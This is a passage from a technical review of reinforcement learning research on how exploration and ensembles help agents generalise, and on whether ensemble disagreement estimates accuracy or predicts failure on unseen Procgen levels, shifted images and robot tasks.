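There are two reasons to expect wider experience in training to help in unseen contexts. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrate one of them in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 5 × 5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal in a neighbouring corner four steps away. In the test, it starts in a different corner, eight steps from the goal.

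One experiment compared two Q-learning agents over 100 runs each. One agent usually took the action it rated highest and sometimes acted at random. The other added a bonus to actions it had rarely tried. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from a new corner. The agent that sometimes acted at random did much worse there, even with the best of ten rates of random action. Each agent stored a separate value for every square and action, so neither could generalise from one square to another, and the difference between them came entirely from which squares they had visited.

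In that grid, the agent can reach the test states during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains why exploration might also help with states the agent can never reach during training, such as a maze with a new background colour. In its example, the agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training tasks starts on a different arm and has its own background colour, so an agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one correct action. It can succeed in training by learning which direction goes with each colour, and then fail when the colour is new.

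If the agent also explores the other arms, it sees every colour with every action, so the colour no longer predicts which action to take. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO failed to generalise to new colours, while a version that explored before each episode succeeded. This solution needs only a separate exploration policy, not an ensemble.

### Exploring where an ensemble is uncertain

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu's Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) uses an ensemble to decide where to explore. They trained it on 200 Procgen levels and tested it on the full range of levels, so its test included unseen contexts, unlike those of the other ensembles in this section.

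EDE has five Q-functions, or heads, that share most of one network. Each head predicts a range of possible returns for every action, rather than a single average, so that EDE can separate two sources of uncertainty. One is that states that look alike can lead to different returns, as the opening scenes of two Ninja levels may, and more training data would not change that. The other is too little data, and disagreement among the heads is a sign of it.

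Suppose one head predicts a low return of 2 and a high return of 8 for some action, while another predicts 4 and 10. The variance between the heads is 1 for the low return and 1 for the high one, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1. The average predictions are 3 and 9, and their variance of 9 is the uncertainty that more data would not remove. EDE explores using only the epistemic part:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\; Q(s,a') + c\,\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}(s,a')$$

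Here $Q$ is the average of the heads' estimates, $\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$ is the square root of the epistemic variance, and $c$ sets how strongly the agent explores. During training, 64 copies of the agent play at once, with values of $c$ from 18 down to 0.5. The heads never play separately, so the variety in the data comes from the copies exploring to different degrees.

On new levels, EDE's median score across the 16 games was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it extends. Its average was similar to IDAAC's. The results for individual games were uneven:

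| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE scored higher than PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight. In BigFish and Dodgeball, it scored higher than PPO in training and kept a larger share of that score on new levels (80% against 40% in BigFish). In Climber, it scored much higher than PPO on the training levels but barely higher on new ones. In Heist, it matched PPO in training but scored lower on new levels. Better exploration in training therefore does not reliably narrow the generalisation gap. BigFish, which had one of the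 largest gains, was also the game that Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu used to tune the method.

On new levels of Heist, Maze and Miner, EDE scores lower than a policy that sees no image. ExpGen, which explores during the test when its members disagree, made its largest gains in Maze and Heist. In those two games, acting well when uncertain may matter more than having seen more states in training.

### Exploration or averaging

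EDE's gains could come from exploring better or simply from averaging five estimates. Jiang and colleagues tested several partial versions on new Procgen levels:

| Version | Result on new levels |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | Worse than a single DQN agent |
| DQN that explores where its ensemble disagrees, without predicting a range of returns | Worse than a single DQN agent |
| QR-DQN with the epistemic bonus | Better than QR-DQN |
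| The same, with a bonus for total uncertainty | Much worse than with the epistemic bonus |
| QR-DQN whose copies explore to different degrees, without an ensemble | Worse than QR-DQN with the epistemic bonus |
| EDE, with both the epistemic bonus and the varied copies | Better than either alone |

The comparison between the two bonuses is the most informative because both versions have the same kind of ensemble and average its estimates in the same way, so the difference in their results must come from where they explore. The first two rows also show that having several Q-functions is not enough, although the methods in those rows both do well on Atari.

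Averaging over the heads may still contribute to EDE's performance on new levels. QR-DQN with the epistemic bonus differs from plain QR-DQN both in having several heads and in how it explores, and none of the experiments trained EDE as usual and then let a single head choose the actions on new levels. Lin and colleagues compared one member with the whole ensemble, and repeating that comparison on unseen levels would show whether averaging helps.

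## Whether disagreement on unseen inputs predicts failure

EDE uses disagreement among its heads to find states where it has too little training data. Disagreement might also predict when a trained agent is about to fail, and measuring it requires no rewards or correct answers. On images like those in the training set, two classifiers disagree about as often as each one errs. Disagreement is less reliable in unseen conditions. It has helped researchers find policies that cope with new conditions, but ensemble members can make the same mistake, and good policies can disagree when several actions are equally good.

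### Two training runs and their error rate

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 34% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the real figure lies close to 34%. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks in each of four ways on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between training runs | Average error | Average disagreement |
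|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The first two rows are surprising because we might expect networks trained on the same images to make the same mistakes. Disagreement also tracked small changes in error when Jiang and colleagues varied width, depth and batch size. A single pair of networks was enough to estimate the error well.

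They prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. An ensemble of many networks is calibrated if, when a share $q$ of its networks choose a class for an image, that class is correct in a share $q$ of such cases.

Take 100 images for which 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the images show cats and 20 show dogs. A random network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Changing the images while keeping the answers breaks the equality:

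| Images that show cats | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 32% | 32% |
| 60 of 100 | 32% | 44% |
| 100 of 100 | 32% | 20% |

Even when the ensemble is calibrated, disagreement does not show which images the networks get wrong. In this example, disagreement is 32% on every image, while the error rate is 20% on each cat and 80% on each dog. On real test sets too, error is higher than disagreement on many images and lower on many others, and the differences roughly cancel out. The result therefore supports using disagreement to estimate average accuracy on a data set, which is easier than detecting failure on a single input.

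Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the correct labels, and with those labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that calibration can be assumed when the new data resemble the training data.

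Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even on the ordinary test set. It was much worse on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, so disagreement remained informative for reasons the proof does not explain.

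They also point out that the proof does not need an ensemble. If a single network's probabilities are calibrated in the same sense, two random draws from those probabilities disagree as often as one draw is wrong. The equality therefore gives no reason to make ensemble members more different.

### Estimating accuracy on shifted data

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

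Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more data sets. When they used the raw rate of agreement between networks as an estimate of accuracy, it was off by 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points on average, depending on the data. They found a better way to use it. The line that Abe and colleagues saw, on which ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images, appears in many of these data sets too. Baek and colleagues discovered that the agreement rates of pairs of networks then lie on nearly the same line, which they can draw without any labels for the shifted images:

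$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on ordinary data}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which makes the points fall on a straighter line. The values of $a$ and $b$, which come from the agreement rates, are 0.870 and −0.239 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog. A network that is right on 95% of ordinary images should therefore be right on 88.3% of foggy ones. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

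The table shows how far the two estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The second column shows how closely agreement followed a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shifted data | Fit of the agreement line | Error of the line method | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 0.997 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images with fog | 0.996 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
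| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.424 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.226 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

The line method works well only where agreement follows a line. Researchers can check the fit without labels, so they can tell in advance when not to trust the estimate. The agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks. For random forests and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope.

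Baek and colleagues studied supervised models, and their method may not carry over to policies, because two policies can disagree without either being wrong. A researcher could still plot the agreement of many pairs of policies on training and new levels, then check whether agreement predicts the policies' returns.

### Choosing policies by how closely they agree

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use disagreement to choose among policies that all did well in training. They rely on what they call the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel: good policies make similar decisions, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. The procedure has five steps:

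1. Train policies that differ only in their random seeds, and keep those that score well in the training conditions.
2. Specify the range of inputs that the policies might meet in the new conditions.
3. For each pair of policies, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in that range.
4. Average these differences for each policy, and discard the quarter of policies with the highest averages.
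5. Recalculate the averages among the remaining policies and repeat until they are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed.

For step 3, Amir and colleagues use a verifier, a program that can prove whether any input in a range makes a network behave in a given way. They use it to check, for example, whether two policies ever differ by 8 or more. If so, they try a larger number next, and if not, a smaller one.

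Suppose policies A, B and C differ from one another by 1 or 2, while D differs from them by 6, 7 and 8. D's average difference is 7 and the others' are between 3 and 4, so the procedure removes D first. It then recalculates the averages, because without D the others fall to between 1 and 1.5.

They tested it on three tasks, with 16 policies each. In Cartpole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The new conditions used a much longer platform and started the cart outside the positions seen in training. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley, and the new conditions moved the goal further up the hill. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It trained with starting rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, and the test used starting rates of up to 8 times that capacity. The table combines their results with those in a longer version of the work,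 *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

| Task | Policies that did well in new conditions | Policies kept | Kept policies that did well | Good policies discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Aurora | 7 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The procedure discarded all 24 bad policies, but also 13 of the 24 good ones. Keeping the same number of policies at random would have had a 2% chance of leaving only good ones in Cartpole, 18% in Mountain Car and 6% in Aurora. Discarding so many good policies is acceptable when one is enough, but a failure warning that flagged more than half of the good policies would be of little use.

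The method can work when most policies are bad, as they were in Cartpole and Aurora, but the bad policies must differ from one another. If all 16 policies had learned the same false rule, the procedure would have kept some of them. In a game such as Heist, where ordinary PPO agents do no better than chance on new levels, there may be no good policy to find.

Worst-case differences also take a lot of computation to find. The Cartpole policies had only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, yet comparing them took 48,000 verifier queries, some running for hours. When the researchers replaced the verifier with 1,000 sampled inputs or a gradient-based search, the procedure sometimes kept bad policies. These networks are much smaller than the image-based policies that play Procgen.

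### Disagreement as a warning during a task

A robot with some warning that it was about to fail could stop or ask for help. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They describe earlier work by Römer and colleagues, in which disagreement between policies tracked task success better than six other measures of uncertainty. Using disagreement to choose which tasks people should demonstrate next reduced the number of demonstrations by at least 22%.

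Keller and colleagues then tested a measure that needs only one policy. It uses the policy's internal activity to measure how far a new situation lies from the training demonstrations. On a benchmark of household tasks, it ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two policies did, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. They also found that a measure can score well on this benchmark mainly by recognising which tasks had few demonstrations. The benchmark is a weaker test of whether a measure can distinguish attempts likely to fail from those likely to succeed within the same task, because random variation between attempts obscures the difference.

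Other detectors have done better than disagreement. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that ensemble disagreement scored well below forward reconstruction error, which compares a model's output with what happened. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions, recommends treating disagreement as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete measure of abnormality.

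### Errors that the members share

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, give the clearest example of disagreement not predicting failure. They trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Planning methods use predictions like these to choose actions and often treat disagreement as a reason for caution, though the networks themselves are not policies.

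The researchers changed the simulation partway through a run and compared each run with an identical one that had no change. The networks received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. In the table, 1 means the change had no effect. The last column gives the distance between the prediction and the next image in the model's own representation.

| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement | Mismatch with the next image |
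|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Sudden increase in friction | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Unexpected shove, first step | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, predictions became much worse while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was visible in the input images, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 and the alarm went off in 3% of runs. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

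Khan and Šiljak traced the failure by altering the networks' inputs. The networks received the speed of the robot's pusher as numbers but had to infer the block's motion from images. They learned to use the block's position and ignore how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed a slippery floor. Since all three networks ignored this evidence, it could not make them disagree. Under familiar conditions, disagreement did predict which one-step predictions would be worst, with a rank correlation of 0.56. This relationship weakened to almost nothing over long sequences of imagined steps, which is how planners use such models.

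The experiment used only three networks, each trained with about 5% of the original model's updates, though the researchers checked the results most likely to depend on this against the original. They expect that a more diverse ensemble would not fix the problem, but they did not test one.

Ensemble members can fail in the same way, for example if they all rely on the background colour in Ninja. Keller and colleagues note that members often converge to similar functions.

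Comparing a policy with itself over time has a similar weakness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects erratic behaviour from changes in a robot's planned actions. A robot that steadily repeats a useless action is not erratic, so the monitor also uses a vision-language model to check from images whether the task is progressing.

### Different actions that are equally good

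False alarms are most likely in states with more than one good action. If left and up are equally short routes to the cheese and ten policies split evenly between them, the preferred actions differ in 25 of the 45 pairs, an action disagreement of 56%, although none of the policies is wrong. An alarm with a threshold of 30% would go off. ExpGen, which requires six of its members to agree in Maze, would start exploring and take some extra steps.

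Robots that learn from people can also face this problem, because demonstrators may do a task in several valid ways. More demonstrations would not remove that variety, so it should not trigger a warning meant to signal missing knowledge.

Amir and colleagues' procedure may have discarded good policies for other reasons as well. It scores each pair of policies by the largest difference between them anywhere in the specified range, including at combinations of inputs that may never occur together. Two policies could therefore behave identically in every state they reach and still score badly. In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the distance between two policies counts only inputs on which both push in the same direction. Disagreement over whether to push left or right therefore did not directly cause those rejections, but harmless differences in force could have.

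Combining signals can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) monitors a single policy and predicts failure only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its proposed actions vary widely. This rule predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule requiring only one of the conditions. It would still miss a policy that is consistently wrong in an unfamiliar state. Amitai and Amir's method of weighting disagreements by their consequences could also reduce false alarms when the choice between actions is harmless.

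### How a diversity term changes the signal

Ensemble members trained separately tend to differ where the data are consistent with several answers, so their disagreement can indicate missing knowledge. A diversity term also makes members differ, and their disagreement then partly reflects the strength of that term.

Suppose ten classifiers all label a set of images correctly, so their average error and disagreement are both 0%. Adding a diversity term then makes one classifier choose a wrong class on each image, though not always the same classifier. Average error rises to 10%, but disagreement rises to 20%, because 9 of the 45 pairs of classifiers include the wrong one. In a state with several good actions, a diversity term could raise disagreement without adding any errors.

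A diversity term can also make familiar and unfamiliar states harder to tell apart. If members disagree in 5% of comparisons on training levels and 25% on new ones, an alarm based on disagreement can separate the two fairly easily. If a diversity term raised disagreement on training levels to 20% and left it at 25% on new ones, the ensemble would look more diverse, but most of the warning would be lost. An alarm with a threshold set before the change would go off far too often on training levels.

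A diversity term might make disagreement a better predictor of failure if it stopped members from relying on the same false cue. To do that, it would have to make them differ on inputs outside the training data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) trains an ensemble of Q-functions to agree in the training environments and disagree outside them, then treats high variance as evidence that a new environment is unfamiliar. However, the policy does not always fail in an unfamiliar environment, and detection may depend on which unfamiliar examples the ensemble was trained on.

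Researchers could test how a diversity term affects a failure alarm based on disagreement by training the same ensemble with and without the term. They could set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate on successful episodes, then compare how many failures each detects on new levels. Yang and colleagues trained both versions, as did Zhumabekov and colleagues, but neither group checked whether disagreement predicted which orders or days would go badly.
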